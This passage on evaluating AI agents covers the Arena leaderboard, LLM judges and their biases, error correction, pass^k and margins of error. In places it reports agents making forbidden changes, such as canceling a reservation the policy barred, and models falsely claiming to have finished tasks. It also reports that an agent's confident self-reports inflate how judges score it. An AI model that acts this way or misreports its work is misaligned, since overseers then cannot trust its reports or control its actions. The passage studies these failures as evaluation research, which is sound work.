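LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also says the difference between the two identical models is ordinary noise, because their error margins overlap.

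LMArena is right about the noise. If a developer tested 27 identical models with error margins of about ±20 points, roughly as in the experiment, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average, and new votes would remove the error. But a developer's versions usually differ, and if one wins because its answers are longer or more flattering, new votes will confirm its lead. LMArena replies that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but votes do that only if the voters' favorite is also the most useful model. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address this incentive to game the ranking.

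The two sides also disagree about training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. When they trained a model on a mix with 70% arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answers that a language model grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the trained model. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since LMArena runs the site and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

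### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has adopted some of the critics' suggestions. According to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (as of April 30, 2026), it keeps a public list of retired models. If a developer tested a model privately before release, the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. The new votes help correct scores that were high by luck, but developers can still pick the version that pleases voters most, because they may test several versions privately, see the results and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and limit the number of private versions. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the developers.

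Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. The rankings don't necessarily favor paying customers, but publishing every private score is now more important because it would let outsiders check whether they do.

In October, Arena introduced an index that goes beyond preference votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. The index checks whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A month earlier, Claude models had held the first three places in the preference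 ranking. The two rankings don't include all the same model versions, but the difference suggests that the model people prefer in a chat may not be the one that reports its work most accurately.

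## Language models as judges

A person who spent five minutes on each conversation would need 180 hours to grade 2,160 of them. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, graded that many twice for $5.10. An LLM judge can also assess qualities that no test or database check covers, such as whether an explanation was clear. But some judges pass almost everything, and an evaluator has to compare a judge's verdicts with people's to find out whether it does.

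### What the judge reads and how it answers

In the kettle conversation, the agent gave a return deadline of 60 days instead of 30. A judge that reads only the transcript can't know this is wrong, so the evaluator has to supply the policy as well. A typical setup looks like this:

| | Conversation | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | The transcript with tool calls and results, the policy, what the customer is owed | The bug report, the code change, sometimes the reference patch |
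| An item in the rubric | The agent gave the correct return deadline | The program sets the value before reading it |
| The answer | Met, not met or unknown, with a quotation | Valid or invalid, with a reason |

A judge's instructions often have to be very specific. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a judge looks for false claims by a support agent. The customers often repeat something false that an earlier representative supposedly told them, so the prompt limits the judge to counting false claims in the agent's own lines. The prompt also includes what the customer is really owed. The judge must quote the agent's words for every false claim, and a program could then check that the agent wrote them.

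A judge model can give a score, a category or a choice between two outputs. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce research code, gives the judge a reference solution and three categories: wrong logic, right logic with smaller errors, and completely correct. Choosing the better of two outputs helps rank agents, but it doesn't show whether either output is good enough.

Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. The evaluator then has to decide how to count those trials. Sending them to a person is safer than leaving them out, which could inflate the score, as leaving out empty replies did for one small model on the airline tasks.

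Each rubric item should test one thing. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark graded by five LLM judges, requires items to be clear, measurable and independent of one another. "The agent was polite and gave the right deadline" should therefore be two items. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that listing what the judge should look at also permits it to ignore everything else. If no item mentions privacy, an agent that reads out another customer's address could get full marks. A final item for any other serious problem would help.

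### A rubric for each bug

Shared rubrics help human judges as well as models. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three Google developers judge 52 patches that had passed their tests. When each developer used a rubric they had written, their agreement was only 0.31 on a version of kappa for several raters. When two of them used the same rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84.

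The team then built a judge based on this finding. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the bug report and the reference patch, and two developers correct it. The judge reads the bug report, the new patch and the rubric, then answers "VALID" or "INVALID" with a justification. The developers have to review the rubric only once per bug, but their review is necessary, since they changed 44 of the first 50 drafts.

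One reason for the changes was that drafts required details found only in the reference patch. The paper's example of a finished rubric may still do this. In that example, the program reads a value before setting it, and the rubric requires the fix to go in the class definition. Setting the value in every constructor (the code that creates an object) should also work, but the judge would have to reject it, just as an overly strict test would.

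On the 81 patches where three people had independently agreed, the judge's kappa with them was 0.75. On all 115 patches it was 0.57, and people had rejected 35% of the patches that the judge accepted. That error rate is too high for the judge to approve patches alone, but it rarely rejected a good patch, so it could safely filter out the worst ones.

### One judge or one for each criterion?

Judges do better with narrow questions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three model judges agreed strongly with people on specific checks of coding agents' logs, such as file reading. The models had trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions overall, because this meant tracking every action through a long log.

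When a judge answers several narrow questions at once, the presence of one question can still change its answer to another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts when it sees one criterion at a time with its verdicts when it sees the whole list. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same answer both ways for about 89% of the individual criteria, but all the answers matched in only 36% of the conversations. Changing only the order of the list could reverse a verdict. Repeating an identical request almost never did, so rerunning the judge wouldn't reveal the problem.

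Judges also show a halo effect, as human raters do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in twelve models that scored student essays. The result depended heavily on the method, but on the two sets of essays where people and models scored the same qualities, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each criterion. This keeps the other criteria from influencing each verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. It also costs more, because ten criteria require ten readings of the transcript. An evaluator could save money by using separate judges for the criteria that decide whether a trial passes and one judge for the rest.

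Judging each criterion separately causes a problem when one criterion depends on another. For example, an agent that refunds the wrong order shouldn't earn credit for explaining the refund well. The evaluator has to write such dependencies into the scoring, because a judge given only the explanation can't apply them.

### Four graders for 2,160 conversations

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Sungbin Im tested whether an LLM judge can stand in for an end-state check. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. They attempted each task three times under four conditions, which makes 2,160 trials. Four graders then scored every trial:

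- τ²-bench's own end-state check
- an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the transcript and the tool calls
- the same judge with the company's policy added
- a simple rule that compares whether the task calls for any change to the records with whether the agent made one.

When the judge without the policy graded the same trial twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the end-state check on only 56.2% of trials. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the end-state check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed.

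These counts mean that the judge passed about 96% of all trials, which makes both percentages less impressive. The judge was consistent mainly because it passed nearly every trial, since two graders that passed trials at random at roughly that rate would agree about 90% of the time. A grader that passed everything would agree with the end-state check on 53.4% of trials.

### Which grader was right?

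To find out, Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 of the trials without seeing any grader's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy and whether it had been right to change the records or leave them alone. They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

The end-state check agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task in an estimated 81.8% of trials, compared with 58.4% for the judge. Where the two graders disagreed, the end-state check was right roughly three times out of four. But people considered the agent correct in about a quarter of the trials that the check marked as failures.

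Im also tested stronger judges on the labeled trials. In this table, every judge had the full transcript:

| Grader | Agreement with people on the task | Wrong decisions about the records caught (of 53) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | 81.8% | 40 | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 6 | 10 | 1 |
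| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 61.5% | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 34 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 51 | 0 | 40 |
| Passing every trial | 56.8% | 0 | 11 | 0 |

A forbidden change is one that the agent made when it should have refused. In one trial, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy didn't allow. The agent canceled it, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the trial. GPT-4.1 mini passed at least 10 of the 11 forbidden changes in every version of the test.

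The rule was certain to catch all of those 11, because Im counted a trial as a forbidden change only if the agent had changed the records in a task that called for no change, and the rule flags every such trial. The column for wrong decisions is a fairer comparison. The rule caught fewer than half of these, because it can't detect that an agent refunded the wrong amount. It still caught far more than GPT-4.1 mini did, and it requires only one fact about each task.

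GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than the small judge, and its result on the task was statistically indistinguishable from the rule's. Giving it the policy made it catch every forbidden change, but it also failed 40 of the 55 trials that people considered fully correct. It may have applied the policy more strictly than the raters, who accepted a trial if the agent corrected its own mistake before the end. If so, telling the judge about this exception might fix much of the problem. Im didn't test this or any judge from another company.

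None of the graders judged well whether the agent had followed the policy. Answering "yes" every time would have matched the human labels in 68.8% of trials, and all four original graders did slightly worse than that. The human raters agreed with each other on only 74.2% of trials for this question, even after a meeting to clarify it.

### A check that couldn't see the evidence

Im tested whether a model's judgment could also stop a bad change before it happens. In the condition without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline trials and 0.8% of retail trials. In the other three conditions, Im first added a model that checked each planned change against the policy, then let the agent correct a rejected change, and finally let the system stop the conversation. None of these safeguards reduced forbidden changes by a statistically significant amount.

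In some retail trials, the checking model blocked legitimate changes. It received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one trial, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the model kept rejecting a valid change because it found no confirmation of the status. The conversation ended without the change, and the LLM judge passed the conversation anyway. Evaluators should read exactly what a judge received before attributing a bad verdict to the judge itself.

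### Order and length

Research on the best-known biases of LLM judges dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human judgments of the answers. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early work found that LLM judges agreed closely with people but favored answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the first two again with 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026. Older studies had found that swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict in 25–50% of cases. The median rate is now about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers.

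Position bias varies widely between judges. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no preference for either position, while Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though it was the most repeatable judge in the study. Newer models aren't necessarily less biased, since GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

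Bias toward longer answers seems to have nearly disappeared in the same study. The correlation between an answer's extra length and winning was below 0.011 for every judge. This is surprisingly low, because longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge should choose them somewhat more often. The measure may not have been sensitive enough. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) still finds a length bias in three of the four judges it compares. Evaluators can test their own judge by adding harmless padding to a few outputs and regrading them.

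Norman and colleagues also show why a judge that ranks high on one benchmark can rank low on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and second to last on JudgeBench. MT-Bench mostly measures agreement with people's preferences, and a judge can be good at that without being able to recognize a wrong answer.

### Confident wording

The way an output is presented can affect a judge's choice as much as its content does. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had judges choose between two pieces of code and added cues to the prompt, such as a claim of authority for one option, without changing the code. The cues improved accuracy when they favored the right answer and reduced it, sometimes drastically, when they favored the wrong one. Adding distracting material lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better unit test from 77% to 63%.

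An agent's transcript is full of such cues because it includes the agent's own account of its work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) finds that a confident account raised an agent's judged success to about 20 points above its real success. If a developer trains an agent to get high scores from the judge, training will favor whatever wording raises those scores, even if the agent doesn't intend to inflate them.

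The best protection is to give the judge evidence that the agent didn't write. An evaluator can require the judge to support each verdict with a tool result, and can remove the agent's commentary where the records are enough. Including some tasks with an end-state check also helps. If the judge's pass rate rises from one version to the next but the check's pass rate doesn't, the agent has probably become more persuasive without becoming more capable.

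### Favoring its own answers

It is hard to tell whether a judge that prefers its own answers is biased, because those answers might be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. In the paper's main medical test, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Judges favored answers from other models in their family by about as much. Hiding which model wrote each answer made almost no difference. Epoch AI saw a similar pattern in its own work, where models preferred their own output to better work by people.

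But some apparent self-preference is poor judgment. A model that can't solve a math problem may approve its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake again while grading. It might just as easily approve another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing judges with models of similar ability. On one set of math problems, the average self-preference almost disappeared, but on a general knowledge test, seven of the eleven models still showed it.

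An evaluator can mostly avoid the problem by using a judge from a different company than the agent's model. That isn't possible when comparing agents from every major company, so the evaluator should use several judges and report whether the ranking depends on the judge.

### When 66% means 60%

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the pass rate. To measure these error rates, people label a sample of trials as good or bad, and the judge grades the same sample. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends splitting the labels, so that the evaluator improves the judge's prompt on one part and measures its error rates on another. Using the same labels for both would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

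Suppose the judge passes 90% of the good trials and 30% of the bad ones. If 60% of an agent's trials are really good, the judge passes 0.9 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 66% of them. In general:

*p* = *g* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*)

Here *p* is the pass rate that the judge reports, *t* is the true rate, and *g* and *b* are the shares of good and bad trials that the judge passes. Solving for *t* gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

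*t* = (*p* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*)

With the figures above, that is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60. The size and direction of the error depend on how good the agent is:

| True pass rate | Pass rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low, so a true improvement from 60% to 70% shows up as only six percentage points.

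### How certain is the corrected rate?

The evaluator only estimates *g* and *b*, so the corrected rate is less certain than the raw one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this approximation for its variance:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *g*(1 − *g*)/*m*₁] / (*g* − *b*)²

The judge grades *n* trials, and people label *m*₀ bad ones and *m*₁ good ones. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, in *b*, and in *g*. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

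With 1,000 judged trials and 100 labels of each kind, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Judging a million more trials would only reduce it to about 8 points, because the uncertainty in the judge's error rates would remain. If people instead labeled 200 randomly chosen trials of the agent and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points.

| Method | Estimate | Margin in points |
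|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts on 1,000 trials | 66% | 3, but the true rate lies outside it |
| Verdicts corrected with *g* and *b* | 60% | 10 |
| Verdicts corrected by the average difference | 60% | 6.5 |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | 7 |

The third method is simpler. People label 200 random trials from the agent under test. The evaluator compares the judge's pass rate on those trials with the pass rate from the human labels, and subtracts the gap, here 6 points, from the judge's overall rate. This correction fits only that agent, whereas the evaluator can reuse *g* and *b* for later ones.

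Lee and colleagues' formula gives the accuracy a judge needs before the corrected rate is a better estimate than one from human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad trials must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favorable case, where the agent succeeds half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the requirement, though GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

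A very lenient judge makes the correction useless. Im's estimates imply that GPT-4.1 mini passed about 97% of the trials in which the task was handled correctly and 92% of the others. Because *g* − *b* is only about 0.045, an error of one point in the reported pass rate moves the corrected rate by 22 points. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy passed about 77% and 30%, respectively, so the same error moves the corrected rate by two points.

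*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in real use that detected about a fifth of the known failure patterns in conversations with transaction agents. If such a judge reports no failures, the company using it has learned almost nothing about how many there are and needs human labels to find out.

### Reusing the labels

Reusing *g* and *b* saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate with every agent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this assumption when it corrects a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of review comments using only 164 labeled pairs.

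For agents, the assumption can easily fail. Suppose a new version writes more confident messages and the judge now passes 40% of its bad trials instead of 30%. If the true rate is still 60%, the judge passes 70% of all trials, and the old correction adjusts this to 67%. The developer would see a seven-point improvement that hadn't happened. The evaluator therefore needs at least a small set of fresh labels for each new agent, especially for bad trials that the judge might pass, and has to measure the error rates again after changing the judge's model or prompt.

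### When there is no single right label

The correction needs a true label for every trial, and Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disputes. A matter of taste has no true label, for example when 60% of raters like an apology and 40% find it irritating.

Suppose 60% of raters approve of an apology, and the evaluator treats the majority view as the truth. A judge that approves the apology is then 100% accurate, while the raters average 60%. The judge seems better than people only because the majority vote removed their disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines this effect in software engineering, where evaluators also compare judges with pooled human labels. It is fairer to use each person's agreement with the other raters on the same items as the baseline, and to report results separately for items where people agree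 and where they don't.

Majority labels can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) finds that judges chosen with the usual validation methods can perform up to 34% worse than judges chosen with its alternative methods.

When raters disagree, an evaluator should check whether the question is unclear before concluding that their tastes differ. At Google, a shared rubric greatly improved agreement about patches. Im's raters also agreed more often about policy after their meeting, but mostly because both had started answering "yes" more often, and their kappa hardly changed, from 0.32 to 0.31. A stricter definition can also produce agreement by ruling out a reasonable opinion, and a judge calibrated to that definition will reject work that some customers would have liked.

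When people really disagree about a reply, the judge should predict what share of them would approve. For the apology, it should predict about 60%, and an evaluator can test such predictions by collecting several people's ratings of each reply. The corrected pass rate then becomes an average approval rate, and an average of 60% could mean that everyone likes six replies out of ten, or that six people out of ten like every reply. In the first case the developer should fix the bad replies, and in the second the agent may need to speak differently to different customers.

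## From single grades to a reliable score

Several graders may score the same trial, and an evaluator has to combine their grades into one result. The evaluator then combines hundreds of results into a score. Choices at either stage can change which agent looks best.

### Three refund trials, three winners

Suppose a company grades refund conversations on correctness, policy and tone, each from 0 to 1. To pass, a trial needs a 1 on both correctness and policy, and at least 0.4 on tone.

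- In trial A, the agent verifies the customer and pays the right refund, but is curt.
- In trial B, the agent is charming and pays the right refund, but never checks who the customer is.
- In trial C, the agent is charming, verifies the customer, finds the order and works out the amount, but never pays the refund.

The company could require a pass from every grader, or it could take a weighted average, with 40% for correctness, 20% for policy and 40% for tone. With partial credit, trial C gets 0.75 for correctness instead of 0, because the agent completed three of the four steps.

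| Trial | Correctness | Policy | Tone | All must pass | Weighted average | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Pass | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fail | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fail | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Each rule picks a different winner, and under partial credit it is the trial where the customer gets no money.

Developers can also game each rule in a different way. Under a weighted average, a developer can make up for skipped identity checks by training the agent to be friendlier, which is probably easier. Partial credit rewards an agent that starts every job and finishes none. When all graders must pass, exceeding the minimum doesn't raise the score, so a developer may settle for a tone score of 0.4.

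Requiring a trial to pass every grader also makes good trials more likely to fail. If five graders each wrongly fail 5% of good trials, and their mistakes are independent, only 77% of good trials pass all five.

For refunds, a mixture works best. The company can require each trial to be correct and follow policy, then use tone to rank the trials that pass both checks. FrontierCode's blockers work this way. The company should also publish each grader's results separately, because a combined score doesn't show which grader's result changed.

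Partial credit doesn't make a single trial dependable either. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real business software, one model's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although every run started from the same environment.

### pass@k and pass^k

When an agent attempts the same task *k* times, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one trial succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%.

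pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a good test suite that runs on three candidate patches. Without that, the user gets three patches and has to work out which one is right. For an agent that pays refunds, pass^k matters more, since nobody can try a refund three times and keep the best one.

To estimate both, an evaluator runs a task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*:

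pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose an agent passes three of five trials and *k* is 2. The five trials form ten possible pairs. Both trials succeed in three of these pairs and both fail in one, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, and pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36% instead, and this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

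The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks. Averaging the success rates before calculating pass^k gives the wrong answer. For example, if an agent always passes one task and never passes another, its pass^2 is 50%, but squaring its average success rate of 50% would give 25%.

### Twenty attempts at every task

ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft released in August 2026, has 507 customer-service and office-support tasks in areas such as retail, car insurance and hotel bookings. Each task uses a simulated user and an end-state check, and 30 also have requirements for the agent's last reply. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task.

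Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of its trials, but its pass^20 was 47.53%. Kimi-K3 fell much further, from 57.37% to 17.60%. The counts of tasks show why:

| Model | Trials passed | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

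If Opus had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, its chance of passing a given task 20 times in a row would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. It would then probably not have passed any of the 507 tasks all 20 times, but it did so on 241. Opus must therefore be nearly certain to pass some tasks and very unlikely to pass others.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on single trials, so they would help about the same number of customers. But Astra's failures are easier to plan for, because Kimi is unpredictable on most tasks. If a company can work out which kinds of request Astra always handles, it can send the rest to people.

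Most of the 106 tasks that Opus never passed aren't broken. Kimi failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it passed at least 75 of those 106 at least once. Running Opus on them again would probably waste money, but another model might pass them.

A perfect record over 20 trials doesn't prove that an agent is perfectly reliable. An agent with a 95% chance of passing a task has a 36% chance of passing it 20 times in a row. pass^20 measures repeated success on the same task, not the chance of serving 20 different customers correctly. Opus has about a 0.03% chance of passing 20 tasks chosen at random, because they will almost certainly include at least one of its hard tasks.

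The headline pass^20 figures for Opus and Kimi probably come from different formulas. Li and colleagues say they raise each task's success rate to the twentieth power, because the standard estimator gives zero for any task with even one failure. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs then counts as 36% instead of zero. But Opus's 47.53% is 241 out of 507, the result of the standard estimator. With that estimator, Kimi's figure is 13.4%, so the gap between the two models is larger than the paper reports. The choice of formula also affects GPT-5.4. Its pass^20 is 30.62% in the paper but 25.25% in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, although both sources count 128 tasks with a perfect record.

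Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated user. LLM judges flagged it for making something up in about 10% of the conversations where it sent a follow-up message, but people who checked a sample of messages confirmed far fewer of these cases.

### How far off could the score be?

Even a perfect grader leaves some uncertainty, because another set of tasks would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from all the tasks its builders could have written. If an agent attempts each of *n* tasks once and passes a share *p*, the standard error is:

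standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points either way. A score of 60% on 50 tasks has a margin of about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks when an agent is new, because early changes tend to have large effects. That is enough to detect a jump from 30% to 70%, but not to confirm an improvement of five points. Well-known benchmarks can be nearly as small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a score of 60% on a single run has a margin of error of about 12 points.

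The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for faulty tasks or biased graders. It is also unreliable for extreme scores, since an agent that passes every task gets a margin of error of zero.

### More tasks or more trials?

Running each task several times reduces the uncertainty, but only up to a point. Suppose the evaluator runs each of *n* tasks *K* times:

variance of the score = (*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

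*V* is how much the agent's true success rate varies from task to task, and *W* is how much the result varies between trials of the same task. Extra trials of the same tasks reduce only the uncertainty from *W*, because they give no information about how the agent would do on other tasks.

In one of Miller's examples, the agent's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. That gives these margins:

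| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 13.9 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 6.9 |

Running 200 tasks once gives a more precise score than running 50 tasks any number of times.

Extra trials helped even less with Claude Opus 5 on ThinkingBox-Bench, because it nearly always gave the same result on most tasks. Its margin was 3.7 points after 20 runs and would have been about 4.1 after one. Treating all 10,140 trials as separate tasks would give a margin of 0.9 points, which is far too small.

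Repeated trials are still necessary for pass^k. They are also the right choice when the evaluator cares only about these particular tasks, as in a regression check. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that, in that case, only the variation between trials needs measuring.

### When 50 tasks are really ten

The basic formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Suppose 50 tasks come in ten groups of five, and an agent that passes one task in a group passes all five. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and the margin for a score of 60% grows from 14 points to 30.

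Real groups are rarely that uniform, so Miller measures how similar the results are within each group. For every pair of tasks in the same group, the correction multiplies their differences from the average score. If the tasks tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the margin grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the margin tripled.

Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, and an agent that knows Django well may do better on all of those tasks. The usual margin of error, 3.5 points for a score of 80%, is therefore probably too small.

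Trials can be correlated too. Anthropic warns that several may fail because of the same memory shortage, in which case they provide little more information than one failure.

### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose agent A scores 80% and agent B scores 77% on the same 500 tasks. If an evaluator knows only the two scores, the margin on the difference is 5.1 points, and A's lead could easily be chance. But both agents faced the same easy and hard tasks, so the evaluator can ignore the tasks where they got the same result. If only A solved *a* tasks and only B solved *b*, then:

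standard error of the difference = √[*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*] / *n*

| | Only A solved | Only B solved | A's lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with similar strengths | 20 | 5 | 3 points | 1.9 points |
| Agents with different strengths | 85 | 70 | 3 points | 4.9 points |

A is clearly better in the first case, while the second is inconclusive. The published scores are identical in both, so a reader needs the results for each task to tell the two cases apart.

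Detecting a small lead still requires a large benchmark with this method. Miller estimates that detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time takes about 1,000 tasks, even if results don't vary between trials. Extra trials help because the comparison has already removed much of the variation between tasks. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 tasks, running ten trials per task instead of one reduces the smallest difference an evaluator can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

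### The same agent on another day

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score varies when the same agent is run repeatedly. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two settings for randomness, and ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Within each of the twelve combinations, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst.

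Setting the models' *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero didn't solve the problem. In theory this makes a model deterministic, but small rounding differences in the computation can still change a word. In two such trials of a Django task, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in one trial and "Let me check" in the other. In the first trial it searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

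A temperature of zero can also make an agent worse. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

At the median level of variation in the study, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement 80% of the time, and 36 runs to detect a one-point improvement. The result applies only to those 500 tasks. The best model in the study solved about 64% of them. Scores for current agents that solve nearly all of them should vary less, because tasks that an agent almost always passes add little variation.

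### Memory, crashes and scaffolds

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows how much the computer running a test can affect the score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic first treated these amounts as strict limits, so its system shut down any container that went over, even for a moment. With no limits, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher.

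Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of trials to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the score rose by almost four points, mainly because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which fails under a strict memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the calculation from scratch and need very little memory.

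Strict limits therefore favor agents that use few computing resources, while generous limits favor agents that can use more. Both tests are reasonable, but their scores aren't comparable. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends specifying both the memory guaranteed to the agent for each task and a higher limit at which the system stops it. It also suggests being skeptical of leads of less than three points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0.

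Evaluators also have to decide how to count crashes. The ThinkingBox study counts them as failures, while Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of the same benchmark that reports them separately. If 5% of trials crash and the agent passes 60% of the rest, its score is 57% under the first rule and 60% under the second.

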